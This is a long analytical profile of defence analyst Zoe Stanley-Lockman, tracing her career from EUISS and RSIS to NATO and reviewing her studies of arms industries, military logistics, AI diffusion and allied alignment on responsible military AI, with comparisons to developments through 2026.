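# Zoe Stanley-Lockman: from European defence analysis to NATO AI policy

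## Education, early posts and the institutions she worked for

Zoe Stanley-Lockman is a defence analyst who writes about arms industries, military technology and armed forces' use of artificial intelligence (AI). She worked for a European Union research institute, then for a school of international studies in Singapore, and later on innovation and AI policy at NATO. In August 2021 she published two studies of military AI among US allies with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021).

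Stanley-Lockman compared the allies' positions under her own name before working at NATO, where those allies settle common rules. Readers can therefore see what she thought before she had to follow an institution's position.

Common rules matter to an alliance largely because they support interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to communicate, share data and operate together. In CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, one of her two 2021 studies, Stanley-Lockman describes a trial that Australia hosted in November 2018. Engineers from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence closely) tested a command-and-control program called Allied Impact, with components from four of the five. The aim was to let one operator control 17 different unmanned systems. Without such a program, each country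 would need its own operators and screens, and the operators would have to pass messages to one another. More than 100 engineers worked on the software, and the wider exercise involved 450 personnel.

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) applies the term "interoperability" to doctrine, procedures and legal frameworks as well as software. Two forces with compatible radios can still be unable to fight side by side if their governments have authorised different things.

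### Education and student work

The fullest account of Zoe Stanley-Lockman's early career is a short biography on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). She holds a bachelor's degree from Johns Hopkins University and a master's degree from Sciences Po Paris, a social sciences university. PRIO does not give the subject or year of either degree.

While still a student, she worked on dual-use export controls with the US government. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. For example, additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, can produce a replacement valve for a factory or a warship. In *Three A’s Of Military Logistics*, Stanley-Lockman (2018) later listed it among the technologies that armed forces had already begun to use behind the front line. Governments use export controls to decide whether a firm may sell such goods abroad, and to whom. Because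 the goods look the same whoever buys them, a licensing officer has to consider the buyer and the intended use as well as the goods themselves.

She also consulted for US government systems integrators, companies that combine hardware and software from many suppliers into one working system for a government customer. The jobs gave her early exposure to how a state buys commercial technology and tries to stop it from leaving the country, though little should be concluded from student jobs. PRIO names neither the agency nor the firms.

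### Paris and Brussels

Her next known post was at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), in Paris and Brussels. EUISS gives her title as Associate Analyst and her subjects as defence-industrial issues, arms exports and military capability development (deciding what equipment and skills an armed force will need, and then getting them).

The institute is a publicly funded EU agency. It describes itself as the EU's foreign and security policy think tank, whose job is to inform the EU's strategic choices (EUISS, 2025). It does this partly through written work and partly by meeting officials. In November 2025, its experts spent a day in Paris working through scenarios with delegates from the EU Council's working party on Asia and Oceania.

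"Defence-industrial issues" concern a country's defence-industrial base, meaning the firms, laboratories and skills it draws on to develop and make military equipment. Singapore, where she next worked for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), is an example. According to RSIS's *Considerations for the Evolution of Singapore’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026), the country's strategy rests on selective specialisation, strong international partnerships and a focus on what its own forces need. A small state cannot make everything, so it specialises in a few things and depends on partners for much of the rest, so their reliability matters.

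EUISS gives no dates for her time there, so this report relies on her publications as a guide. European Sources Online's *Stanley-Lockman, Zoe*, a catalogue listing kept at Cardiff University, has six items. The latest is an EUISS brief on military logistics that she wrote with Torben Schütz, dated 8 November 2017. She also published an EUISS paper with Florence Gaub in March 2017. The CV of the defence scholar Daniel Fiott (2023) lists her as one of four editors of the institute's *Yearbook of European Security 2017*, but lists only Fiott and one colleague for the 2018 volume.

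She was writing for EUISS by March 2017. By 12 July 2018 she was in Singapore, according to the author note in Stanley-Lockman (2018), an RSIS commentary on logistics. She probably changed jobs in the eight months after November 2017. The July date is firm, but the November date is less certain because an institute can publish a paper after its author has left.

### Singapore

Stanley-Lockman was an Associate Research Fellow at RSIS, part of Nanyang Technological University. In July 2018 the school listed her in its Maritime Security Programme, but PRIO lists her in the Military Transformations Programme, which is part of the school's Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies.

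She most likely moved from one to the other. PRIO's biography is undated, but it describes her part in a PRIO project in the future tense, and that project began in January 2020. The biography therefore dates from around then, roughly a year and a half after the maritime note. It also describes her Singapore post in the present tense, which can mislead readers now because she held that post before NATO.

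Stanley-Lockman's own account of how she came to AI fits this order. In the acknowledgements to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, she credits Michael Raska with encouraging her to begin studying the ethics and governance of military AI in early 2019. Raska's name appears throughout the publication list of RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme*. It would make sense if she changed programmes at about the time she changed subjects, though neither RSIS nor PRIO gives a date for the programme change or for her departure.

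RSIS set up the Military Transformations Programme in 2003 to study how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. Its researchers write for policymakers and scholars about new weapons and equipment as far ahead as 2040, how these affect the regional military balance, and the norms and arms control measures that might restrain them. In February 2025 its events included an Asia-Pacific consultation on how international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to lethal autonomous weapons. RSIS names no funders in its description of the programme, so the programme's funding is less clear than CSET's.

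The Singapore programme built on her work at EUISS, where she had studied how states make and sell arms. It added the questions of how armed forces use a technology once they have it and who sets limits on that use.

### The Oslo project

The PRIO project was *Warring with Machines*, which the philosopher Gregory Reichberg led from January 2020 to December 2023 with a grant from the Research Council of Norway. According to PRIO, it aimed to develop an ethical framework for designing and using AI in military technology. The researchers worked broadly within virtue ethics, which starts from the character a person needs to act well rather than from rules or consequences. They were interested in the people at every level of command who serve alongside AI-enabled machines. They asked who answers for the result when software takes over functions that a soldier or officer used to perform, and how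 training should change so that the person can still answer for it. They planned to produce guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning.

Stanley-Lockman was one of 18 external members of the PRIO project, which was a side affiliation and not a job in Oslo. PRIO lists her affiliation as Nanyang Technological University. The other members included ethics teachers at American military academies, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the law professor Frank Pasquale and Bruce Swett of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. PRIO does not record how long each member stayed, so the project's dates can't be taken as hers.

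Her planned contribution differed somewhat from the project's main line. PRIO describes her task as placing machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, in a "socio-technical context". That means studying the software together with the people and organisations around it. Her part covered defence economics, management and the conditions of military operations, along with lessons that might carry across alliances. Virtue ethics focuses on the individual soldier, while an analyst of procurement and alliances looks at the ministry that bought the system, the staff who tested it and the foreign unit that has to work next to it. Both approaches matter to the question of responsibility, and she went on to pursue the second.

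### A NATO paper before any NATO post

Her first visible link with NATO came in December 2020, when the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school in Rome for officers and officials, published *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), a research paper on how the alliance should adopt AI. Stanley-Lockman was one of its four authors, and Andrea Gilli was the lead. Co-writing the paper did not make her a NATO employee, but it was meant for the people drafting the alliance's policy. General André Lanata, then the NATO commander in charge of modernising its forces, wrote in the foreword that the study would inform a NATO AI strategy.

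Lanata gave his own view of ethics there, writing that ethical reflections "are essential but must not slow us down". Anyone who works on responsible AI inside a military organisation will hear some version of this, and it fairly describes the pressure on the subject when she was moving into it.

### CSET and the question of a sponsor

CSET is the youngest of the institutions, and its funding is the easiest to trace. Georgetown launched it in early 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, which brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Other early supporters included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation.

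CSET gives policymakers analysis of new technologies and their effect on security, and it works close to government. By the time of the larger grant, it had former staff at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from what its own researchers think is missing, according to its *Funding Policy*. The same document lists Microsoft, the AI company Scale AI and the defence contractor Leidos among donors in the $15,000 to $199,999 band. CSET does not date the individual gifts, so the list does not show who was funding it in 2021, but Open Philanthropy was clearly the dominant donor.

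Stanley-Lockman's relationship to CSET is less clear. In both briefs she calls herself "an analyst researching military innovation, emerging technologies, and defense cooperation" and names no employer. She adds that the views are her own and not those of any organisation, so the briefs cannot be read as the position of RSIS, CSET or NATO.

Both briefs are full of advice to the US Department of Defense, which is normal for CSET, a think tank whose funding policy rules out lobbying but lets researchers assess which actions would serve security. Stanley-Lockman mentions no commission in either author note or in the acknowledgements, and CSET mentions none in its online presentation of the *Toolbox*. In the acknowledgements, she instead traces the idea to Raska's encouragement in 2019, and says that Igor Mikolic-Torreira helped her turn it into a project and that Margarita Konaev worked on the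 ethics brief "as if it were her own". Stanley-Lockman does not say whether CSET paid her for the work, or on what terms.

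## Arms industries and the spread of military technology: her work in Europe and Singapore

From 2015 to 2019 Stanley-Lockman wrote mostly about who makes weapons, who buys them and how long a country can keep a technical lead. She wrote about AI early on, but as one technology among several. She kept returning to diffusion, the spread of a military technology to other states or groups, with or without the developer's consent.

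### The United States, Silicon Valley and the European allies

*Defence & technology*, her brief for EUISS (2015), dealt with the American third offset strategy. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. In the first, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons because conventional forces looked too expensive. In the second, after the Vietnam War, the Pentagon turned to stealth aircraft, precision-guided munitions and new surveillance platforms. Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, launched the initiative behind the third in September 2014, while Russia and China were modernising their forces.

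Stanley-Lockman thought this round would be harder, because the Pentagon no longer controlled the technology it wanted. Commercial firms led in some of the fields, and much of the other technology was dual-use. The Pentagon had just opened an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. It had 12 employees and a budget of $1.75 million for 2015, rising to $5 million a year. Venture capitalists could offer a start-up more money and more freedom. She also quoted William LaPlante, then an assistant secretary of the US Air Force, who said, "If we buy commercial, so can everybody else," meaning that the Pentagon would not have exclusive use of the products it bought.

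The American plan contained no guidance on allies, so she sketched two roles for Europe. The first was to work out, with the Americans, how to fight with the new equipment. She thought owning a technology mattered less than knowing how to use it together. Strategists from both sides of the Atlantic had done similar work between 1975 and 1988 in a series of meetings called the European-American Workshop, where they helped NATO develop a concept for attacking an enemy's follow-on forces.

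She was more doubtful about the second role, joint research and production. Washington wanted each ally to specialise in a niche so that nobody paid twice for the same work. But a defence-industrial base provides jobs and supports sovereignty, and the niches would be unequal, with some countries getting fast-growing fields and others getting fields with high sunk costs and little demand. She preferred that Europeans spend more of their own money on research. Across the member states of the European Defence Agency, the EU's body for joint military projects, research and development spending fell by more than 20% between 2007 and 2013, to €8.3 billion. Early-stage research, which comes 5 to 25 years before production, accounted for about 1.1% of defence spending.

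Her point about unequal niches is good because it explains why governments that agree on efficiency in principle still don't divide the work. She paid less attention to the chance that Washington would become an obstacle. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, lists unpredictable US policy among the main barriers to cooperation, along with European positions on China and Washington's limited room for European interests.

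At the end of the brief, Stanley-Lockman predicted that even if the third offset strategy worked, its lead would be shorter than those from the first two, and that export controls and sanctions could at best delay others in catching up.

### European budgets

In March 2016 she and Katharina Wolf published *European defence spending 2015*, a brief for EUISS. They split the 2015 spending data by region and by category to see how defence ministries were changing their priorities. For years governments had promised to spend "more wisely" because they could not spend more. Budgets were now starting to recover, and she and Wolf asked whether governments would still spend wisely when they had more money.

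Wolf (2016) had set out the totals in a separate note less than three weeks earlier, using figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The world spent $1.563 trillion on defence in 2015. The United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Russia accounted for more than half of that, and Europe for roughly 14.5%, or about $227 billion. Wolf wrote that Europe had largely reversed its cuts. The joint brief more cautiously described the free fall as "finally slowing down", which could mean that spending was still falling.

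### Japan: from aid to arms sales

Two of her other studies from these years concern countries whose place in the arms trade was changing. Pejsova and Stanley-Lockman (2016), in *Japan's policy shift*, examined what Japan had done since lifting its ban on arms exports in April 2014. Its first attempt, a large bid to sell submarines to Australia, had failed. They argued that Japan had since found an easier route through development aid. It promised the Philippine coast guard five leased patrol aircraft and ten vessels, and a 2014 aid package for Vietnam included six second-hand patrol boats. Japan's aid rules prohibit military use, but both recipients had territorial disputes with China, and the Philippines was to use its new vessels to defend its claims in the South China Sea. Calling the transfers "aid" let Japan and the recipients avoid affronting Beijing directly.

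Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had lifted the ban partly to make new Japanese weapons cheaper through larger orders, but the authors noted that supplying second-hand boats would not help with that. They saw a better prospect in India, which was negotiating to buy 12 amphibious aircraft for an estimated $1.6 billion. They concluded that Japan's motives were more strategic than economic.

Events have supported them on the direction of policy. On 21 April 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi removed nearly all restrictions on arms sales to Japan's closest partners, including sales of lethal weapons, according to *Japan's New Defense Export Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Pajon (2026) traces a continuous line of reform from Abe in 2014 to Takaichi. Japan has agreements on transferring defence equipment with 17 countries, including the Philippines,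 Vietnam and India, according to its Cabinet Secretariat. The economic half is still unsettled twelve years after the ban ended. Japanese firms are now allowed to sell far more abroad, but CSIS treats it as an open question whether they will.

Stanley-Lockman returned to the region in a chapter on Europe's defence ties with Northeast Asia in *Guns, engines and turbines* (Pejsova, Duchâtel and colleagues, 2018). EU countries supplied 29% of South Korea's arms imports between 2007 and 2017 but only 7% of Japan's, so ties with Japan, at least, had room to grow. In her introduction, Pejsova complained that member states treated such sales as ordinary business while Brussels talked about values.

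### Arab states as arms makers

In *Defence industries in Arab states*, Gaub and Stanley-Lockman (2017) studied the same kind of change among buyers in the Middle East. They sorted what governments hoped to gain from arms production into strategic, economic and symbolic goals. The distinction is useful because one factory can meet one goal and fail to meet another. Building an armoured vehicle locally is a poor investment if it costs more than importing one, but it may still protect a government from a supplier who stops deliveries, and the government can display the vehicle in parades as a national symbol.

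The study focused on Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Egypt has the oldest and largest arms industry in the Arab world, and it has long depended on American firms for purchases and joint production. Gaub and Stanley-Lockman found that some states in the region were newly determined to become self-reliant in technology and operations. Former customers were becoming manufacturers, which changed their dealings with the firms that used to supply them and shifted the region's strategic balance. Two months later, Stanley-Lockman (2017) applied this analysis to the UAE in *The UAE’s Defense Horizons*. She saw the country's investment in its arms industry as a bid for military credibility, which it hoped to earn by using equipment better and by exporting its own.

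Despite the Gulf states' determination, self-reliance has come slowly. The Gulf Research Center puts the share of Saudi military spending that stays in the country at 24.89% at the end of 2024, against a target of more than 50% by 2030. The UAE aims to go from 10% to 30% by the same year. Much of the progress depends on "offsets", which require a foreign arms firm to invest part of a contract's value in the buying country and are unrelated to the American offset strategies. CSIS's *Indigenous Defense Industries in the Gulf* describes offsets as a source of money for joint ventures and new products, but also as an opportunity for fraud. A state can buy a production line much faster than it can train engineers to design the next product, and IAI, an Italian research institute, judges some of these programmes unrealistic about how much know-how a buyer can absorb. It describes the results so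 far as mixed.

### Technology behind the front line

While writing about arms makers, Stanley-Lockman also studied how new technology affects the armed forces that buy it. In *The military and the machine*, for EUISS (2016), she wrote about AI that harms nobody directly, rather than "killer robots". She expected it to matter soonest in command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, where software can recognise faces, clean up shaky video and find patterns in large volumes of images and text. It would also catch things that tired analysts miss on long shifts.

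She then asked which activities machines would take over, a more precise measure than counting lost jobs. A battle captain, the officer who manages the flow of information during an operation, might have less paperwork and guard duty. Warrant officers, the senior technical experts, would need to understand networks and algorithms that keep changing, whereas their predecessors had to know every part of a vehicle. Commanders might trust their subordinates more if both received more reliable information, or they might have less reason to talk to each other. She also warned that if events moved too fast for people to process, forces could come to rely on machines without deciding to.

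A year later she and Torben Schütz turned to supply and maintenance in *Smart logistics for future armed forces*, for EUISS (2017). Armies call their combat troops the "teeth" and everyone who supplies them and repairs their equipment the "tail". The tail had been growing since the Industrial Revolution, and Stanley-Lockman and Schütz asked whether technology could reverse that. In outline, their system would use cheap sensors on vehicles and equipment to report wear and fuel levels to a central point. Software would identify what needed inspection or repair and prioritise deliveries. A 3D printer near the unit would make the spare part, and an unmanned aircraft would deliver it.

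Parts of this already existed. A new program had spared US airmen four hours a day of planning air-to-air refuelling by hand. Drones had cut the average aircraft inspection from two hours to 15 minutes. In Afghanistan, unmanned K-MAX helicopters had carried more than 1,800 tons of cargo on 1,730 flights. Schütz and Stanley-Lockman were cautious about printing. They thought it would shorten waiting times but do little to reduce the volume of goods, since the printers and raw material still have to be transported.

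They also saw risks. Networked supply systems give an enemy more to hack, and convoys without people are easier to cut off. They warned against copying the commercial practice of "just-in-time" delivery, in which a firm holds almost no stock, because war upsets plans and a force without reserves cannot exploit a sudden opening.

In a July 2018 RSIS commentary, Stanley-Lockman wrote that automation, AI and additive manufacturing would have their greatest impact on military logistics and support (the "tail") rather than on combat forces (the "teeth").

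For AI, the public record of 2025 and 2026 suggests the opposite. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). According to the same article, AI agents will come into wide use in logistics and maintenance over the next few years. European armies appear to be no further along. Finabel (2025), which works on cooperation among European land forces, was still writing about the "transformative potential" of new technology in supply, repair and medical support.

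Bombing campaigns get more news coverage than better spare-parts forecasts, so AI may be saving more hours in depots than outsiders have counted. Still, her 2016 alert holds up better than her 2018 commentary. She had said that AI would affect intelligence and command first, and it did. But she underrated how short the step is from sorting intelligence to choosing targets. Software that ranks images of buildings is not lethal in itself, but somebody can use the ranking to plan a strike.

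Later accounts support the warning about reserves. Germany's armed forces had set their stocks of spares and ammunition for routine operations, exercises and crisis management abroad. European Security & Defence's *The role of logistics in the Bundeswehr* (2026) describes them as gradually adapting those stocks to collective defence. CSIS's *Power Projection and the Logistics of Modern War* concludes that each side in current conflicts keeps attacking the other's supplies, and that no innovation removes the basic problem of sustaining heavy fighting over great distances. Schütz and Stanley-Lockman had also hoped that logistics would bring European forces together, since every mission needs it, but the European Defence Agency still describes it as mainly a national responsibility, without a coherent set of capabilities across Europe.

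### What an armed force needs besides the algorithm

Stanley-Lockman returned to the subject of diffusion in *Why the Sky is not Falling* (RSIS, June 2019), a commentary for a defence technology summit in Singapore whose theme was the spread of technology. She granted that controlling the spread of AI looked daunting, then asked what else organisations, and armed forces in particular, need in order to use it and to limit its unwanted diffusion. One answer can serve both purposes, because if an armed force needs scarce things besides the algorithm, a rival who copies the algorithm still lacks the capability.

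Her earlier publications identify several of those scarce things. In 2016 she noted that the pool of AI talent was small and that defence ministries had to compete with venture capitalists for it. She also wrote then that many algorithms do not fit new settings, even when the software is open source, because each setting is so particular. Orderly data was lacking too. In the logistics brief, she and Schütz reported that combat troops trusted common sense over the forecasts in their spreadsheets because the armed forces had no standard system for managing the information.

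Organisation also belongs on the list, and it became the subject of her academic work on the US military. She compared how the individual services bring in commercial technology, and asked why their methods still differ when they face the same rivals and market. Users keep changing software while they work, so it does not follow the old order in which a ministry buys something and then deploys it. In late 2019, for example, the US Navy employed two full-time coders, helped by others in their spare time, to work on 25 software tools for the crews of its P-8 patrol aircraft. A foreign navy could copy these tools but still lack the arrangement that keeps them up to date.

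The strongest objection is that capable models are now cheap and openly available. This weakens the premise about fit most. An image classifier trained on one army's drone footage may well fail on another's, but a general-purpose language model can summarise reports, write code and draft plans in fields it was not specially trained for. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, where export licensing cannot control it. The model also eases the shortage of engineers, since it can write some of the software a ministry would once have needed them to write.

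That weakens her case but does not refute it. The American campaign in Iran needed intelligence to feed into the software and aircraft to act on the results, and a downloaded model comes with neither. General-purpose models also fail in unfamiliar ways and are open to hacking and manipulation, as Foreign Policy notes, so a careful force has to test and secure them before relying on them. Armed forces that cannot meet these needs may possess AI but cannot use it on a large scale. The same needs are much less of an obstacle to a small group that wants to break into a computer network and can tolerate frequent failure. In 2015 Stanley-Lockman had named al-Qaeda and Islamic State among those gaining access to sensitive technology, and her later argument applies least to groups of that kind.

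## Responsible military AI among allies: the two CSET studies of 2021

Stanley-Lockman took up the ethics of military AI in early 2019, at Michael Raska's encouragement. That November she gave a conference talk on whether the EU's civilian principles for trustworthy AI could work in defence, which she later adapted into a table for *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*. Some principles fitted well, such as documenting a system so that others can audit it, but others didn't. For example, an armed force can't promise never to deceive people, because it often wants to surprise an enemy.

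In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for its use of AI, which an independent advisory board had spent 15 months preparing. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. No ally had adopted anything equivalent when CSET published the study in August 2021, and Stanley-Lockman wanted to know how closely the thinking of six allies matched that of the United States.

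### What she compared

Stanley-Lockman defined responsible military AI by how defence organisations bring AI into service. They should respect the moral reasoning behind the use of force, obey the law and improve compliance with it, and reduce risks and unintended consequences for international security. The last requirement goes further than the Pentagon's five principles, which concern the department's own systems, because it includes arms control and diffusion, her older subject. A ministry that tested its software carefully but let it spread to a hostile group would not meet her definition.

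She left out autonomous weapons. Diplomats had discussed them at the UN since 2013, while few people were studying the ethics of mission-support software, cyber detection or intelligence analysis. Defence ministries also have more say over those systems than over treaty talks. Because the United States had kept a separate policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, leaving the subject out made the American principles easier to compare with other countries' views. She admitted that the two subjects are hard to separate, since many governments treat both as "military AI". Some of the software she did study can still contribute to harm, since similar software helped the US military prioritise targets in Iran.

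She worked only from public documents, and sorted the allies by how much they had published.

| Ally | Her group | Main public document | Its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Articulated | Military AI strategy (2019) | Ministry strategy without formal principles |
| Australia | Articulated | *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020) | Technical report from one workshop |
| United Kingdom | Emerging | Defence laboratory's introductory guide (2020) | Guidance with no duty to follow it |
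| Canada | Emerging | Ethics framework for human enhancement (2017) | Research report, not government policy |
| Germany | Nascent | White paper on a future combat aircraft | Work of Airbus and a research institute |
| Netherlands | Nascent | Study of AI risks to national security (2020) | Technical report on risks, not ethics |

The comparison is rough because the documents differ so much in kind. A secretive ministry with strict internal rules would rank below an open one with weak rules. Japan and South Korea had published nothing she could use, so she left them out.

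Australia had the most concrete tools. A developer fills in a checklist and a risk matrix, and for a high-risk project the contractor also writes a plan for handling legal and ethical problems. The defence department can use that plan in its legal review of a new weapon. A small Australian firm followed the method when it built Athena AI, which identifies battlefield hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack, and alerts the user when its confidence is lower. The French ministry planned to rank each function at the design stage by how critical it is, then set a matching threshold for safety, security and explainability. Stanley-Lockman found little in the French strategy about systems whose behaviour changes after design.

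### National control and American suppliers

One row of her comparison table covers control over technology. France's entry is sovereignty, Australia's is sovereign capability, and the Netherlands' is dependence on foreign technology companies and the danger of lock-in. The American, British and Canadian cells are empty, and Germany is not in the table. She warned readers not to interpret an empty cell as disagreement.

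The French strategy uses the term *maîtrise* to mean the ability to harness and govern a technology. Suppose France wants to buy an American weapon that uses AI to recognise vehicles. The ministry classes weapons as critical applications that it must be able to audit, so it would ask what data trained the model and how the developer configured it. The American firm may own that data and refuse to share it, or US law may forbid the transfer. France would then have to treat the weapon as "uncontrolled", however well it performed in trials. It could buy a European system that works less well, or make an exception to its principle and buy the American one.

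It is hard to tell how much of this is ethics and how much is protectionism, which Stanley-Lockman noted. France has arms firms to protect, but a ministry that can't inspect a weapon will also struggle to answer for what the weapon does.

The tension has grown since. Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, writes that many European governments are weighing cooperation with Washington against the risks of dependence, and increasingly want control over data and digital infrastructure too. Even so, the top five American defence start-ups have won six contracts with European governments.

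The American cell would no longer be empty either, because the Pentagon now also wants control over technology that somebody else built. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's AI policy in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department says in its January 2026 strategy that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

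### Why she wanted allies to align

Her central argument runs as follows:

1. Allies' ethical frameworks for military AI differ.
2. These differences shape what each government authorises its forces to use, and their rules of engagement, the orders on when and how they may use force.
3. Forces under different authorisations and rules may be unable to operate together.
4. Allies should therefore align their frameworks early.

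Stanley-Lockman acknowledged that the allies' frameworks did not differ much in 2021. All the allies wanted people to remain responsible for decisions and accepted that existing law applied. The differences came mostly from civilian rules that some countries carry over into defence. The Australian method included a right to challenge an AI system's output. Canada's defence department has to follow the government's rules on automated decisions, and some EU states apply data protection law to their defence sectors although they don't have to. Such rules could complicate a shared personnel database, but they seem less likely to split a coalition in combat.

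She offered warnings, but no actual cases, of ethical differences between allies leading to different rules of engagement. She cited General Denis Mercier, then one of NATO's two top commanders, who told the alliance's leadership in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences could endanger its members' ability to operate together. But many of the documents she compared are not binding, so they are unlikely to have changed what any soldier is allowed to do.

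Her best example comes from France, where army doctrine ties a soldier's right to kill to the risk to his own life, and some senior officers ask whether fighting from a distance still meets that condition. If the United States sent software to a joint operation while France sent troops, the French might feel that only their soldiers were in danger. That disagreement is plausible, but it could arise even between two countries that had signed identical principles.

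Coalitions have also worked under different national rules for a long time. In Afghanistan, governments restricted where their troops could go and what they could do, and commanders planned around them. The restrictions caused resentment and delay, but the coalition kept operating for years.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the main obstacles to allied cooperation on military AI are practical. Some allies lack the money and skill to build it. Data is hard to pool because raw imagery and intercepts can reveal how a country collects intelligence, and allies store them in incompatible formats. AI also speeds up operations, which leaves governments less time to agree. Lin-Greenberg considers ethical differences too. In one survey, 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, against 52% of Americans,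 and he thinks either government might restrict an ally's use of them on its territory. But if he is right about data, two allies with the same principles could still fail to share a picture of the battlefield.

Lin-Greenberg also shows how allies have overcome such problems. In the 1970s the Warsaw Pact modernised its forces, which cut NATO's time to deliberate before an attack from a week to four days. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures when there was no time for a political decision. In Afghanistan, forces from more than three dozen countries started with separate computer networks, and NATO built one that connected them. The United States and Singapore focused their 2019 AI agreement on disaster relief, which few voters in either country would object to.

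His point about speed helps Stanley-Lockman's case, however. National restrictions work because officers have time to consult. When a commander learns that the German contingent can't take a task, he or she can give it to another. If software ranks targets within seconds, using data from several allies, nobody has time to consult, and it is harder to keep one country's restrictions separate from the shared result. The allies would have to settle their rules beforehand. This argument is a forecast, since neither author could point to a coalition that had fought this way.

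She wrote that a failure to align would "inevitably undermine" the allies' ability to work together. Her note to that sentence cites a comment about banning autonomous weapons, the subject she had set aside. Different rules make a coalition slower and more expensive to run, but seldom make it impossible. Early agreement is still worthwhile because it costs less than rebuilding software later. NATO's members agreed on six common principles two months after her study appeared. She also saw that governments might misuse such agreements by contributing only ethics, and so "doing" AI on the cheap.

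### Using agreements that already exist

Shared principles have little effect until engineers and officers work on them together. In the *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, the other CSET study, Stanley-Lockman argued that the Pentagon could begin with arrangements it already had, without long negotiations or a common budget. She reviewed science and procurement agreements, staff exchanges, and multilateral bodies including NATO, the Five Eyes and the AI Partnership for Defense. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had first convened the partnership, a forum of 16 countries, in 2020.

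She put forward testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) because she thought others had neglected it. TEVV checks that a system works as intended before and during use. A test shows how a machine-learning system behaves under the test conditions, but the result may not hold if the system moves from desert to coast. A system that keeps learning can also come to behave differently from the version that passed, and an enemy may have corrupted the training data before testing began.

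Testing on an ally's range exposes a system to conditions its developers did not have in mind. If the system performs well there, engineers learn that it is robust, and the ally has a reason to trust it. The United States had bilateral test agreements with 11 countries that let each side use the other's facilities and pay for each test. This avoids the arguments over money that would come with a jointly owned site. The main drawback is that test data exposes a system's weaknesses, so allies may not want to share it.

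Procurement agreements could ease the data problem that Lin-Greenberg describes. Some allow annexes that list the technical information two countries will exchange, and the first exchanges could cover methods of writing software, which are less sensitive than sensor data. Allies could also pay for research on federated learning, in which each country trains a model on its own machines without sharing its data. By one estimate, this took ten times as much computing as training on pooled data, so Stanley-Lockman recommended it only for narrow purposes. Another obstacle is that contractors own the data under most defence contracts, so governments can't exchange it.

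Staff exchanges were already under way, with a Dutch officer at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and a British one at the Defense Innovation Unit. The US services also had scientists around the world, but no common directory of their work, so the Pentagon could not easily use what they learned. She suggested detailed standards for NATO, which might, for example, require developers to record the lighting in their training images so that an ally knows where the system is likely to fail.

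The biggest gap she found was in the Indo-Pacific, where only Australia and New Zealand could use American test agreements. Japan, South Korea and India had none, though Japan had a procurement agreement and South Korea a narrower one on quality assurance. The gap is awkward for a plan she justified largely by competition with China. She proposed small projects like the one with Singapore at first, and more formal agreements later.

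The *Toolbox* is convincing on what the agreements permit but has less on why governments had not already used them this way. Five years later, Stanley-Lockman's claim that the will to cooperate was "not in doubt" is the weakest in the paper.

### Washington's position in 2026

She expected the United States to lead on responsible military AI, because it had adopted principles first and allies were already copying them or defining their own in relation to them. She was right for about three years. The State Department brought more than 50 countries into a declaration on military AI and autonomy, as Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin recall in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense. The United States also endorsed the documents from the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023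 and Seoul in 2024.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Delegates blamed transatlantic tensions for some countries' reluctance to sign, Waldersee reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Even so, the 45 states listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) include all six allies from Stanley-Lockman's study, as well as Japan and South Korea.

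The Netherlands and South Korea started these summits and sponsored two UN resolutions on military AI. In 2021 she had placed the Netherlands in her lowest group and South Korea in none, so her groups were a poor guide to who would take the initiative. But she did suggest that countries with nascent views might be more active in multilateral settings, as the Dutch have been. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* now proposes that such middle powers continue the summits and take on some of the capacity-building once done under the American declaration.

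The Pentagon's 2020 principles remain in force, and a 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work for applying them. But the department closed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that year. In August 2025, according to GAO, it moved the successor office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under a lower-ranking official. The January 2026 strategy puts speed first and calls for an "AI first" force.

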